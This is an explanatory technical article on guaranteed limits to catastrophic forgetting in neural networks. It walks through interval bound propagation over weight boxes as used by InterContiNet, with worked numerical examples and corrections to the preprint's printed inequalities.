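# Interval bounds on neural network outputs: how guaranteed limits on forgetting are derived and where they apply

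## What is forgetting in a neural network, and why is it hard to rule out?

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. The network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, often quickly and almost completely. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Many methods reduce it, but very few put a limit on how bad it can get. One small family of methods does, beginning with InterContiNet in 2022. This algorithm confines every weight to an interval and calculates the worst that any network within those intervals could do on an earlier task.

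A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants in it, its weights. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $\phi_\theta(x)$ for the output on an input $x$. In classification the output is a list of raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. Training needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For logits $z$ and true class $y$ it is

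$$l(z,y) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,z_i-z_y}\Big).$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The second form shows that only the gaps between logits matter. The loss falls when the true class's logit rises and grows when any other logit rises. With two classes, the loss is about 0.13 if the true class's logit is 2 and the other is 0, and about 2.13 if the two logits are swapped. The loss on a task $T$, written $\ell(T,\theta)$, is the average over the task's examples. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the true class has the highest logit.

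Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the current data. When training switches to a second task, the data no longer include the first, so the weights drift away from values that suited it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, since the effects of many small changes on older tasks might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead found drastic forgetting, even after a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

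Forgetting in continual learning is an unwanted loss, unlike unlearning, which deliberately removes chosen data or concepts from a trained network.

### Three versions of the problem

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends on what the network has to predict at test time. The standard illustration is split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digit images into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

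In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task number with each image, so it only has to choose between two known digits. In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive the task number and uses the same two labels for every task, which for these pairs means classifying each digit as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it also does not receive the task number, and it must identify the digit from all ten. It therefore has to distinguish a 0 from an 8 even though it was never trained on both in the same period.

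Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on all three versions of this sequence in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, the paper that introduced InterContiNet. The figures below are average accuracies (in per cent) over the five tasks at the end of the sequence. The two methods in the middle rows are discussed below.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
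|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

Plain gradient descent, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, has an almost respectable score in the first column. In the third it scores 19%, about what a network would get if it classified 8s and 9s almost perfectly and got every earlier digit wrong. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little unless the reader knows which column it refers to.

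### What the usual remedies guarantee

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known penalty method. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed to train on a new task B with the loss

$$\ell(B,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta^A_i\big)^2,$$

where $\theta^A$ holds the weights at the end of task A and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, a statistical quantity that near a minimum matches the second derivative of the loss. It is large for weights that mattered to task A. The authors compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer for the important ones. The unequal stiffness does real work: when they gave every weight the same stiffness, the network kept more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

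The quadratic penalty still lets weights move, however. If the new loss pulls on a weight with slope $g$, the weight settles at a distance of $g/(\lambda F_i)$ from its old value, which a larger $\lambda$ shrinks but never brings to zero. A bigger problem is that the penalty approximates the old loss only near the old weights and treats each weight separately, so it misses the damage that two changes may do together when each is harmless alone. Even a small penalty at the end of training therefore does not bound the old task's loss. For three or more tasks, Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, also found that summing the penalties is poorly justified and liable to count the data of earlier tasks twice.

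Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than in its weights. It records the old network's outputs on the new task's inputs before training, then penalises departures from them during training. This requires no old data, and it did much better than EWC in the class-incremental column above. But the penalty applies only to the new inputs, such as pictures of 8s, so the outputs on old inputs, such as pictures of 0s, may still change. Van de Ven and colleagues report that the method tends to work when the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure, but that in general the current inputs are not guaranteed to be suitable substitutes for the old ones.

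Replay is the more direct remedy. It keeps some of the old examples, or trains a second model to generate imitations of them, and adds their loss to the loss on the new examples. It is perhaps the most widely used approach, and van de Ven and colleagues think it may be necessary for large and complex problems. But because training minimizes the sum, the loss on the old examples can rise if the loss on the new ones falls by more. Even zero loss on the stored examples would not guarantee low loss on the old examples that were not stored. Some data, such as medical records, may also be too sensitive to keep.

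Giving each task its own weights is the one existing remedy with a true guarantee. Progressive networks add a branch for each new task, and PackNet reserves part of a fixed network for it. Later training does not change the old weights, so the old outputs stay exactly the same. However, someone has to specify which set of weights to use for each input. Otherwise the system must work out the task on its own, which van de Ven and colleagues point out is a class-incremental problem again. And if the weights are completely separate, nothing learned on one task can help with another. A guarantee would therefore be useful for a single shared network that is given no task number at test time.

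### The problem with its constraint stated

Penalties and replay are substitutes for a condition that is easy to write down. Wołczyk and colleagues, following earlier work on replay, state the training of task $j$ as

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(T_j,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(T_m,\theta)\le \ell(T_m,\theta^*_m)\ \text{ for every } m<j,$$

where $\theta^*_m$ are the weights right after task $m$. In words: do as well as possible on the new task, provided that no earlier task's loss exceeds its value at the time when the network learned that task.

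If every earlier step respected its constraints, leaving the weights unchanged always satisfies them. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) observe more generally that making no update is trivially safe. The difficulty is finding weights that satisfy the old constraints and are also good at something new, and checking those constraints once the old data are gone.

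Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) made the first of these difficulties precise in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They allow any yes-or-no criterion for having retained a task, such as a loss below some threshold. Each task then has a set of acceptable weights, and a learner that never forgets must, after every task, hold weights that are acceptable for all tasks so far. Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. If the sets can take shapes that make this decision NP-hard, then perfect continual learning is also NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

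A small construction (not theirs) shows how awkwardly shaped sets of acceptable weights can make the problem hard. Suppose each task accepts a list of weights if at least one of three conditions holds, each requiring either that a particular weight be at least 1 or that it be at most −1. One task might accept $\theta_4\ge 1$ or $\theta_7\le -1$ or $\theta_9\ge 1$. If "at least 1" stands for true and "at most −1" for false, each task is a clause of a logical formula, and finding weights acceptable to all the tasks means solving 3-SAT, a classic NP-hard problem. Each task is trivial to satisfy alone, but the "or" makes its acceptable set a union of pieces, so a search for weights that satisfy every task may have to try a great many combinations of pieces.

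Knoblauch and colleagues' own illustration is less convincing. They take linear models that must fit every example to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which makes the acceptable sets polytopes (bodies with flat sides). They cite Tiwary (2008), *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, to show that intersecting these sets is hard. But the hard problems in that paper involve listing all the corners or faces of an intersection. The polytopes in the example are given as lists of inequalities, so one can combine the lists and use linear programming, which takes polynomial time, to find a common point or show that there is none. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, repeat the claim about polytopes, then avoid the difficulty by assuming that all tasks share a best solution.

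Neural networks are still a hard case because the sets of weights that perform acceptably on each task are curved and irregular, and no short list of linear inequalities describes them. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular sequence of tasks may be fairly easy. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a network with far more weights than it needs probably has a good solution for the new task close to the old one. This is often a decent reason for hope in practice, but it does not bound how much the network forgets.

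### Keeping only a box

The way out that Wołczyk and colleagues took is to stop working with the acceptable sets and to keep, inside each of them, a region with a convenient shape. The shape is a box: weight $i$ may lie anywhere between $a_i$ and $b_i$, independently of all the others. Two boxes intersect coordinate by coordinate. For each weight, take the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends:

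$$[a_i,b_i]\cap[a_i',b_i'] = [\max(a_i,a_i'),\ \min(b_i,b_i')].$$

If one task allows a weight between 0.2 and 0.8 and another allows it between 0.5 and 1.1, both allow 0.5 to 0.8. If the resulting lower end is above the upper end for any weight, the boxes have no point in common. Computation and storage both grow in proportion to the number of weights, with two numbers stored per weight, regardless of the number of earlier tasks.

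Replacing the set of acceptable weights with a box inside it preserves the guarantee, because every network in the box is still acceptable, but it leaves less freedom to learn. For example, take a model with two weights and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and a first task with a single example that has input $(1,-1)$, target 0 and tolerance 0.1. The acceptable weights are those with $|w_1-w_2|\le 0.1$, which form a long diagonal strip. Within the unit square, the strip covers 19% of the area, but the largest axis-aligned box inside it covers only 1%.

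Suppose that training ended at $w_1=w_2=0.2$ and that the box runs from 0.15 to 0.25 in both directions. The second task requires an output of 0.9 on the input $(1,0)$, with the same tolerance, so $w_1$ must lie between 0.8 and 1.0. The weights $(0.9, 0.9)$ solve both tasks perfectly. They are in the strip but outside the box, so a learner that kept only the box has to give up either the second task or its guarantee on the first. The problem gets worse with more weights. If the output is a sum of a thousand weights with alternating signs and the tolerance is still 0.1, a box of equal intervals can allow each weight to move by at most 0.0001 either way.

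Peng and colleagues warn that storing only part of the acceptable set may exclude the solutions that later tasks need. Knoblauch and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a learner that never fails must retain at least one representative of every distinct kind of solution still open to it. They use this to explain why replay, which keeps an approximate record of the old tasks, usually beats penalties. A box discards most of these solutions by design. Wołczyk and colleagues write that boxes bring the NP-hard problem back to polynomial time, which is best read as replacing a hard problem with an easier one, in which some solvable sequences of tasks no longer have a solution. Even then, the search for the best weights inside a box is still ordinary network training, which is not guaranteed to find them.

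The coordinate-by-coordinate rule also does not help to find a box. A box contains infinitely many networks, and all of them must be acceptable on the old task. Testing a sample, however large, cannot establish this. That requires a calculation that covers the whole box at once, carried out while the old task's data are still available.

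## How do intervals pass through the operations of a network?

Interval arithmetic provides such a calculation. It replaces each number with a range, and each operation returns a range that contains every result the ordinary operation could give. A network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so passing an old example through it in this way gives a lower and an upper limit for every logit. These limits hold for every network in the weight box. The procedure is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP). Earlier work had mostly applied it to fixed weights and uncertain inputs.

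### Sums and products

An interval $u$ has lower end $\underline u$ and upper end $\overline u$. The sum of two intervals $u$ and $v$ runs from $\underline u+\underline v$ to $\overline u+\overline v$.

Subtraction pairs opposite ends, because the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. For example, $[3,4]-[1,2]=[1,3]$. Multiplication takes the smallest and the largest of four products:

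$$u\cdot v=[\min P,\ \max P],\qquad P=\{\underline u\,\underline v,\ \underline u\,\overline v,\ \overline u\,\underline v,\ \overline u\,\overline v\}.$$

The four products of the endpoints are enough to find the product of two intervals. With one factor fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the endpoints. If both intervals are positive, only the product of the lower endpoints and the product of the upper endpoints matter, as in $[0.9,1.1]\cdot[0.35,0.65]=[0.315,0.715]$. With mixed signs, any of the four products may be the minimum or maximum. For example, $[-1,2]\cdot[3,4]=[-4,8]$.

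A network layer involves thousands or millions of such products, and picking out a minimum and a maximum for each one is slow on hardware built for plain matrix multiplication. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, avoids this by storing each interval as a centre and a radius. Write any matrix in the first interval matrix as $m_A+\delta_A$, where no entry of $\delta_A$ is larger in size than the matching entry of $r_A$, and do the same for the second. Their product is

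$$(m_A+\delta_A)(m_B+\delta_B)=m_Am_B+m_A\delta_B+\delta_Am_B+\delta_A\delta_B.$$

The first term is fixed. Replacing every entry in the other three by its largest possible size gives the centre and radius of the result:

$$m_C=m_Am_B,\qquad r_C=|m_A|\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|+r_A\,r_B.$$

These are all ordinary matrix products. In Rump's tests on a parallel computer of the 1990s, the standard method took 614 seconds to multiply two 1000-by-1000 interval matrices. This method took 16 seconds, or 5 seconds with four processors.

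The formula sometimes gives an interval that is wider than necessary. The exact value of $[0,2]\cdot[0,4]$ is $[0,8]$, but the centres 1 and 2 and the radii 1 and 2 give a centre of 2 and a radius of 6, which is $[-4,8]$. In this example, from Nguyen's *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (2010), the radius is 1.5 times the exact one, which Rump proves is the worst case for a single product. The excess is much smaller when the intervals are narrow compared with their centres. If both radii are 10% of the centres, it is at most 5%. The excess can build up over a chain of products, but much more slowly than by a factor of 1.5 per product. In one of Rump's tests, on sums of products of 99 factors each, the intervals were on average up to 1.82 times as wide as those from the endpoint rule. Nguyen lowers the worst-case factor for one product to 1.18 with a method that requires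 nine ordinary matrix products.

### From the input to the logits

A dense layer computes $Wx+b$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of biases, which are weights too. In the first layer, the input $x$ is an old training example, so its radius is zero. The output has centre $m_Wx+m_b$ and radius $r_W|x|+r_b$. Each weight in $W$ widens the output by its radius times the absolute value of the input it multiplies. If a pixel is black (zero) in every image of a task, the weights on it can therefore have any radius without widening the outputs for that task.

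The intervals can be computed by hand for a small network with two inputs, two hidden units, two logits and no biases. In this example, the input is $(1, 0.5)$. The hidden units have weights $(1,-1)$ and $(0.5,1)$, the logits have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and every weight has a radius of 0.1. At the centre weights, the hidden units equal 0.5 and 1. Each has a radius of $0.1\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.15$, so their intervals are $[0.35,0.65]$ and $[0.85,1.15]$.

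The network then applies an activation function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the ends of an interval gives the ends of the resulting interval. It would turn $[-0.2,0.3]$ into $[0,0.3]$, but it leaves the two intervals here unchanged because they are positive. The same rule applies to the sigmoid, tanh and any other function that never decreases.

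In the output layer, both the weights and the values that they multiply are intervals. For the first logit both weights lie in $[0.9,1.1]$, so its lower and upper ends are

$$0.9\cdot0.35+0.9\cdot0.85=1.08\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.1\cdot0.65+1.1\cdot1.15=1.98.$$

For the second logit, the weight on the second hidden unit lies in $[-1.1,-0.9]$, and the ends are

$$0.9\cdot0.35-1.1\cdot1.15=-0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.1\cdot0.65-0.9\cdot0.85=-0.05.$$

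| Quantity | At the centre weights | Over the whole weight box |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | [0.35, 0.65] |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1.0 | [0.85, 1.15] |
| Logit 1 | 1.5 | [1.08, 1.98] |
| Logit 2 | −0.5 | [−0.95, −0.05] |

The logit intervals do not overlap, so every network in the box puts this input in the first class. The value 1.5 is slightly below the middle of its interval because raising both factors increases their product by more than lowering both by the same amounts reduces it. Rump's formula keeps 1.5 as the centre, so it has to widen the interval, and it gives $[1.02,1.98]$ and $[-0.98,-0.02]$.

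A ReLU network can avoid this excess. The values that leave a ReLU are never negative, and Nguyen shows that in such a case four ordinary matrix products give the exact result. Let $h$ stand for the values entering a layer, and write $W^+$ for a matrix with its negative entries set to zero and $W^-$ for one with its positive entries set to zero. Then, before adding the biases,

$$\underline z=\underline W^+\,\underline h+\underline W^-\,\overline h,\qquad \overline z=\overline W^+\,\overline h+\overline W^-\,\underline h.$$

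A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each sum follows the rules for a dense layer. Pooling layers merge neighbouring values. Average pooling averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and max pooling takes the largest lower end and the largest upper end. The two hidden intervals above would become $[0.6,0.9]$ under average pooling and $[0.85,1.15]$ under max pooling.

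### Why the limits hold, and why they are often loose

For any network in the weight box, if the values at one layer lie inside that layer's intervals, the values at the next layer do too, because the interval operations cover every combination of weights and values. The input lies inside its own zero-width interval, so repeating this step through the layers shows that the logits lie inside their intervals, which makes the bound sound.

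*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sound methods, which never verify a false property, from complete ones, which verify every true property. IBP is sound but incomplete, so every network in a box may classify an example correctly even when IBP fails to prove it.

When interval arithmetic gives an interval that is too wide, the main reason is that it treats each occurrence of a quantity as a separate quantity. If $x$ lies in $[0.35,0.65]$, then $x-x$ is zero, but the subtraction rule gives $[-0.3,0.3]$, which is the right answer for two unrelated numbers from the same interval. This is called the dependency problem, and it can only widen an interval, because it adds impossible combinations of values without removing any possible ones. If a formula is continuous and contains each variable only once, interval arithmetic with the endpoint rule gives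 its exact range.

Any single logit of a dense network with a fixed input and one hidden layer meets this condition. Each output weight multiplies one hidden unit, and each hidden weight belongs to one hidden unit, so every weight occurs once in the formula for that logit. In the example, the first logit reaches 1.08 when the hidden weights are $(0.9,-1.1)$ and $(0.4,0.9)$ and both of its output weights are 0.9. It reaches 1.98 when all six weights are at the opposite ends of their intervals.

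The bounds become loose once two quantities depend on the same earlier units. The first logit can be 1.08 only if the first hidden unit is 0.35, and the second can be −0.05 only if that same unit is 0.65. Each value is possible alone, but no network in the box produces both. This affects anything computed from several logits at once, such as the loss.

The same problem occurs inside deeper networks. Suppose one more unit adds the two logits together, with both weights fixed at 1 and no activation function. Adding the logits' intervals gives $[0.13,1.93]$. If we first collect the terms for each hidden unit, the first hidden unit has a total weight between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second has one between −0.2 and 0.2. This gives the true range, $[0.40,1.66]$, which is 30% narrower. The two calculations would agree in ordinary arithmetic, but in interval arithmetic, multiplying before adding can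 give a wider result than adding first.

Intervals become too wide sooner in convolutional networks, because every position uses the same filter. For example, a filter with a single weight $w$ in $[0.9,1.1]$ maps the inputs 2 and 1 to $2w$ and $w$, with intervals $[1.8,2.2]$ and $[0.9,1.1]$. The difference between these outputs is $w$, which lies in $[0.9,1.1]$, but subtracting the intervals gives $[0.7,1.3]$, as though the filter could have different weights at the two positions. The logit intervals of a convolutional network may therefore be too wide even with a single hidden layer.

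The loss of information can also be shown geometrically. If the output weights of the example network are fixed at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and only the hidden weights vary, the possible pairs of hidden values fill a square with sides of 0.3. The logits are the sum and difference of the two hidden values, so the possible pairs of logits fill a diamond. The intervals $[1.2,1.8]$ and $[-0.8,-0.2]$ describe the smallest upright box around that diamond, which has twice its area. Replacing a tilted set with an upright box is called the wrapping effect.

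The next layer starts from the larger set, so the excess can multiply. For example, if a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the box around the result is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. Eight such layers make a full turn and return the real square to where it started, but the computed box is then 16 times as wide as the square.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, call the growth of this looseness with depth inherent to IBP. Other methods track some of the relations between values but require more computation. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, adapt the CROWN algorithm to interval weights. CROWN bounds a network's outputs by linear functions rather than by constants alone.

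### Operations that need their own rules

The endpoint rule for activation functions fails when a function goes down and then up. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assume functions that never decrease and think this is not very restrictive, since most common ones qualify. But many language models use GELU or SiLU, which both dip below zero for moderately negative inputs. GELU is about −0.05 at −2 and 0 at 0, but it falls to −0.17 in between. Evaluating only the ends of $[-2,0]$ would therefore give an interval that is too narrow and an unsound bound. This is easy to fix by using the function's minimum as the lower end whenever the input interval contains the point where that minimum occurs.

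Softmax is the fraction inside the cross-entropy loss that turns logits into probabilities. A naive interval rule for it is sound but very loose. With two scores, the first class gets $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$. If both scores lie in $[0,1]$, the top of the fraction lies in $[1,2.72]$ and the bottom in $[2,5.44]$. Dividing one by the other gives $[0.18,1.36]$, so the probability could apparently be 136%. The trouble is that $z_1$ occurs twice. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_1}$ gives

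$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_2-z_1}},$$

in which each score occurs once, and the exact range $[0.27,0.73]$ follows at once. The same rewriting works for any number of classes. In an ordinary classifier softmax comes after the logits, so a bound on the logits does not need it. Sosnin and colleagues, who also bound the gradients used in training, do.

Attention, the central operation in transformer language models, applies softmax inside the network. It computes a query, a key and a value from each word's representation, each a list of numbers. The product of one word's query with another's key is a score. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. The product rule applies to the scores, but Nguyen's exact shortcut does not, because it requires non-negative values and queries and keys may have either sign. After the first layer,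 the queries and keys also depend on the same uncertain quantities.

The bounds are even looser for the averaging step. Suppose two words each have a proportion in $[0.27,0.73]$ and a value of exactly 1. The proportions add up to 1, so the average must be 1, but multiplying and adding the intervals gives $[0.54,1.46]$. A good rule for attention has to use the fact that the proportions add up to 1.

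Layer normalisation is harder still. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, both computed on the spot. Apply it to the two hidden units of the example. With only two values, the results are always almost exactly −1 and 1, whatever the weights in the box. The step-by-step intervals are hopeless by comparison:

- The mean lies in $[0.6,0.9]$.
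- The differences from the mean appear to lie in $[-0.55,0.05]$ and $[-0.05,0.55]$.
- The variance therefore appears to lie in $[0,0.30]$.

Programs usually add a small constant such as $10^{-5}$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The divisor could then be as small as 0.003, and the output limits reach −174 and 174.

Sosnin and colleagues leave interval division out of their rules because it is difficult when the divisor may be zero, and their networks do not require it. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation still permits guarantees. This is true in principle, because none of $n$ normalised values can be larger in size than $\sqrt{n-1}$, so a finite limit always exists. In the example, however, this limit only places both outputs between −1 and 1. An informative limit needs a rule for the operation as a whole. Batch normalisation poses a further difficulty because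 its stored statistics may change in later training.

### Cost and gradients

Wołczyk and colleagues estimate that computing the centre values and the intervals together takes about three times as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, and Sosnin and colleagues, say the interval pass takes no more than four times as much. Rump's radius can be written as $(|m_A|+r_A)\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|$, which takes two matrix products in addition to the one for the centre, or three in total. Nguyen counts four products because a strict treatment of rounding errors computes the centre twice. Much of this work runs in parallel on graphics processors, and Wołczyk and colleagues report that the training time hardly changes.

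Passing intervals through the network takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the box. Testing the box's corners instead would require evaluating 256 networks for the eight weights in the example, and each extra weight would double that number. In deeper networks, the worst case may not be at a corner.

The limits are also differentiable. Each end of a logit interval is a formula in the centres and radii, built from sums, products, absolute values, maxima and activation functions. All of these have derivatives except at isolated kinks, such as the one that ReLU has at zero, so the usual training algorithms can adjust the intervals by gradient descent. If every weight in the example has the same radius $r$, no larger than 1/3, the lower end of the first logit is

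$$(1-r)(1.5-3r)=1.5-4.5r+3r^2.$$

At $r=0.1$ the slope is −3.9, so widening every radius by 0.01 lowers the limit by about 0.039. Each weight's radius contributes part of this slope. In the first hidden unit, the radius of the weight on the input 1 contributes −0.9, and the radius of the weight on the input 0.5 contributes half that. Among the logit's own weights, the radius of the weight on the first hidden unit contributes −0.35, and the radius of the weight on the second contributes −0.85. An optimiser can use these slopes to keep radii wide where they lower the limit only slightly and shrink those that lower it more.

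### Rounding

All this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The strict remedy is to round outward, with lower ends rounded down and upper ends rounded up. Nguyen notes that this raises the number of products in one interval multiplication by the endpoint rule from four to eight. Outward rounding can also reverse which of the two multiplication rules gives the narrower interval. Rump finds that $[1.2,1.4]\cdot[9.1,9.3]$, computed with two decimal digits, comes out as $[10,14]$ by the endpoint rule and as $[10.3,13.7]$ by the centre-radius rule.

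Parallel hardware may also add the terms of a sum in a different order from one run to the next. According to *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013), this often affects only the width of the interval and the speed of the calculation, but it can sometimes make the result invalid.

PyTorch, the software that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, rounds to the nearest representable number by default, so bounds computed this way hold only up to rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error of one operation is at most about $6\times10^{-8}$, which is tiny compared with logit intervals 0.9 wide. A false guarantee is possible only when a bound is almost exactly at the threshold, and a safety margin larger than the accumulated error prevents this. In the 16-bit formats common for large models, each operation's error is thousands of times larger, so the margin has to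 be correspondingly larger.

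## How do output intervals become an upper bound on the training objective?

Interval propagation gives a lower and an upper limit on each logit for every old training example. A limit on forgetting, however, must apply to the loss on a whole task and hold after any amount of later training. The remaining short steps derive this limit using only sound logit intervals, with no further analysis of the network's internals.

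### The worst logits for one example

The cross-entropy loss falls as the true class's logit rises and grows as any other logit does, so within the intervals it is largest when the true class's logit is at its lower end and all the others are at their upper ends. These are the worst-case logits:

$$\hat z_y=\underline z_y,\qquad \hat z_i=\overline z_i\ \text{ for } i\neq y.$$

The worst-case loss of an example $(x,y)$ over a weight box $\Theta$ is the cross-entropy computed from them:

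$$\hat l(x,y;\Theta)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{\,\overline z_i-\underline z_y}\Big).$$

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) had used the same logits in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train classifiers to withstand small changes to their inputs. Theorem 3.1 of *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* extends the idea to weights, showing that no network in $\Theta$ has a loss on $(x,y)$ above $\hat l(x,y;\Theta)$.

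To prove it, pick any network in the box and call its logits $z$. They lie inside their intervals, so $z_i\le\overline z_i$ for every wrong class and $z_y\ge\underline z_y$. Subtracting gives $z_i-z_y\le\overline z_i-\underline z_y$. The exponential and the logarithm both increase with their argument, so the loss at $z$ is at most $\hat l$. The choice of network was arbitrary, so the limit holds for the worst one too. (The preprint prints the condition for the wrong classes as $y\neq y$, which no class can satisfy. It should be $i\neq y$.)

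This proof relies only on whether the loss rises or falls as each logit increases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use the same worst-case logits to bound accuracy and "soft accuracy", the probability the network assigns to the true class. Regression needs a small change because an output can be too high or too low. The squared error is largest at whichever end of the output interval is farther from the target.

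Suppose that class 1 is the true class in the example network from the previous section. At a radius of 0.1, the lower bound on the first logit is 1.08 and the upper bound on the second is −0.05. The difference, 1.13, is the certified margin, which means that the first logit exceeds the second by at least 1.13 for every network in the box. The worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-1.13})=0.280$, compared with 0.127 at the centre weights. The soft accuracy, which is the probability of the true class, is 88% at the centre weights and at least 76% throughout the box.

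No network in the box has a loss that high. The network with the highest loss has hidden weights $(1.1,-0.9)$ and $(0.4,0.9)$ and output weights $(0.9,0.9)$ and $(1.1,-0.9)$. Its logits are 1.35 and −0.05, so its margin is 1.40 and its loss is 0.220.

### From one example to a whole task

The worst-case loss of a task, $\hat\ell(T,\Theta)$, is the average of $\hat l$ over the task's $n$ examples. It bounds the task's loss for every network in the box:

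$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n l_m(\theta)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n\max_{\theta\in\Theta}l_m(\theta)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n\hat l_m=\hat\ell(T,\Theta),$$

where $l_m(\theta)$ is the loss on example $m$. The second inequality is Theorem 3.1 applied to each example. The first holds because, for any single network, each example's loss is at most the highest that example can have anywhere in the box. On the left, one network has to serve all the examples. In the middle, every example gets its own worst network.

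The average of the per-example maximum losses can be much larger than the maximum average loss. Take a single weight $w$ in $[-1,1]$ and two examples. In the first, the true class's logit exceeds the other by $0.5+w$, and in the second by $0.5-w$. Each example can reach a loss of 0.974, one at $w=-1$ and the other at $w=1$, so the average of the maxima is 0.974. But no single value of $w$ produces both maxima, and the average loss never exceeds 0.588. Both individual maxima are exact, so the gap comes from maximizing each example's loss separately. Even a perfect verifier would give a bound of 0.974 if it handled one example at a time.

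Wołczyk and colleagues use this average to make their training problem manageable. After task $j$, they want a new box inside the old one, of at least some minimum size, whose worst network does as well as possible on the next task:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \ell(T_{j+1},\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Theta\subseteq\Theta_j,\ \ \|\Theta\|>C_{j+1}.$$

Here $\|\Theta\|$ is a measure of the box's size, such as volume. Without the size condition, the best box would be a single point. (The printed formula takes the inner maximum over the old box $\Theta_j$. This is presumably another slip, because the objective would then not depend on $\Theta$.) Nobody can compute the inner maximum directly for a network of realistic size, but gradient descent can lower its upper bound, $\hat\ell(T_{j+1},\Theta)$.

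### Why later training cannot break the bound

Let $\Theta_k$ be the box fixed at the end of task $k$ and $\Theta_j$ the box fixed after some later task $j$. Each new box lies inside the one before it, so $\Theta_j\subseteq\Theta_k$. For any weights $\theta$ in the later box,

$$\ell(T_k,\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\theta'\in\Theta_j}\ell(T_k,\theta')\ \le\ \max_{\theta'\in\Theta_k}\ell(T_k,\theta')\ \le\ \hat\ell(T_k,\Theta_k).$$

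The first step holds because $\theta$ is one of the networks in the later box. The second holds because enlarging a set cannot lower the maximum over it, and the third is the bound just derived. Suppose the example input is task $k$'s only example, and a later box keeps the same centres but halves the radius to 0.05. At the centre weights, the chain is then $0.127\le0.168\le0.220\le0.280$.

Theorem 3.2 is meant to express this, but its second inequality is reversed in the preprint. It puts task $k$'s highest loss over the later box at or above its highest loss over the earlier, larger one. In the example, this would require 0.168 to be at least 0.220. The proof bases this inequality on $\Theta_j\subseteq\Theta_k$, but that inclusion implies the opposite. As printed, the inequality would be useless as a guarantee because it bounds the later worst-case loss from below instead of above. The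 method is unaffected. The text just before the theorem gives the correct inequality for successive tasks, and the conference slides for the same work correctly state that the loss stays below the bound as long as training stays inside the region.

The last quantity in the corrected chain, $\hat\ell(T_k,\Theta_k)$, depends only on task $k$'s data and box. The learner can compute it before discarding the data and never has to revise it. Anyone who kept the data could tighten the bound later, because smaller boxes give narrower intervals. In the example, recomputing the bound at radius 0.05 lowers it from 0.280 to 0.191.

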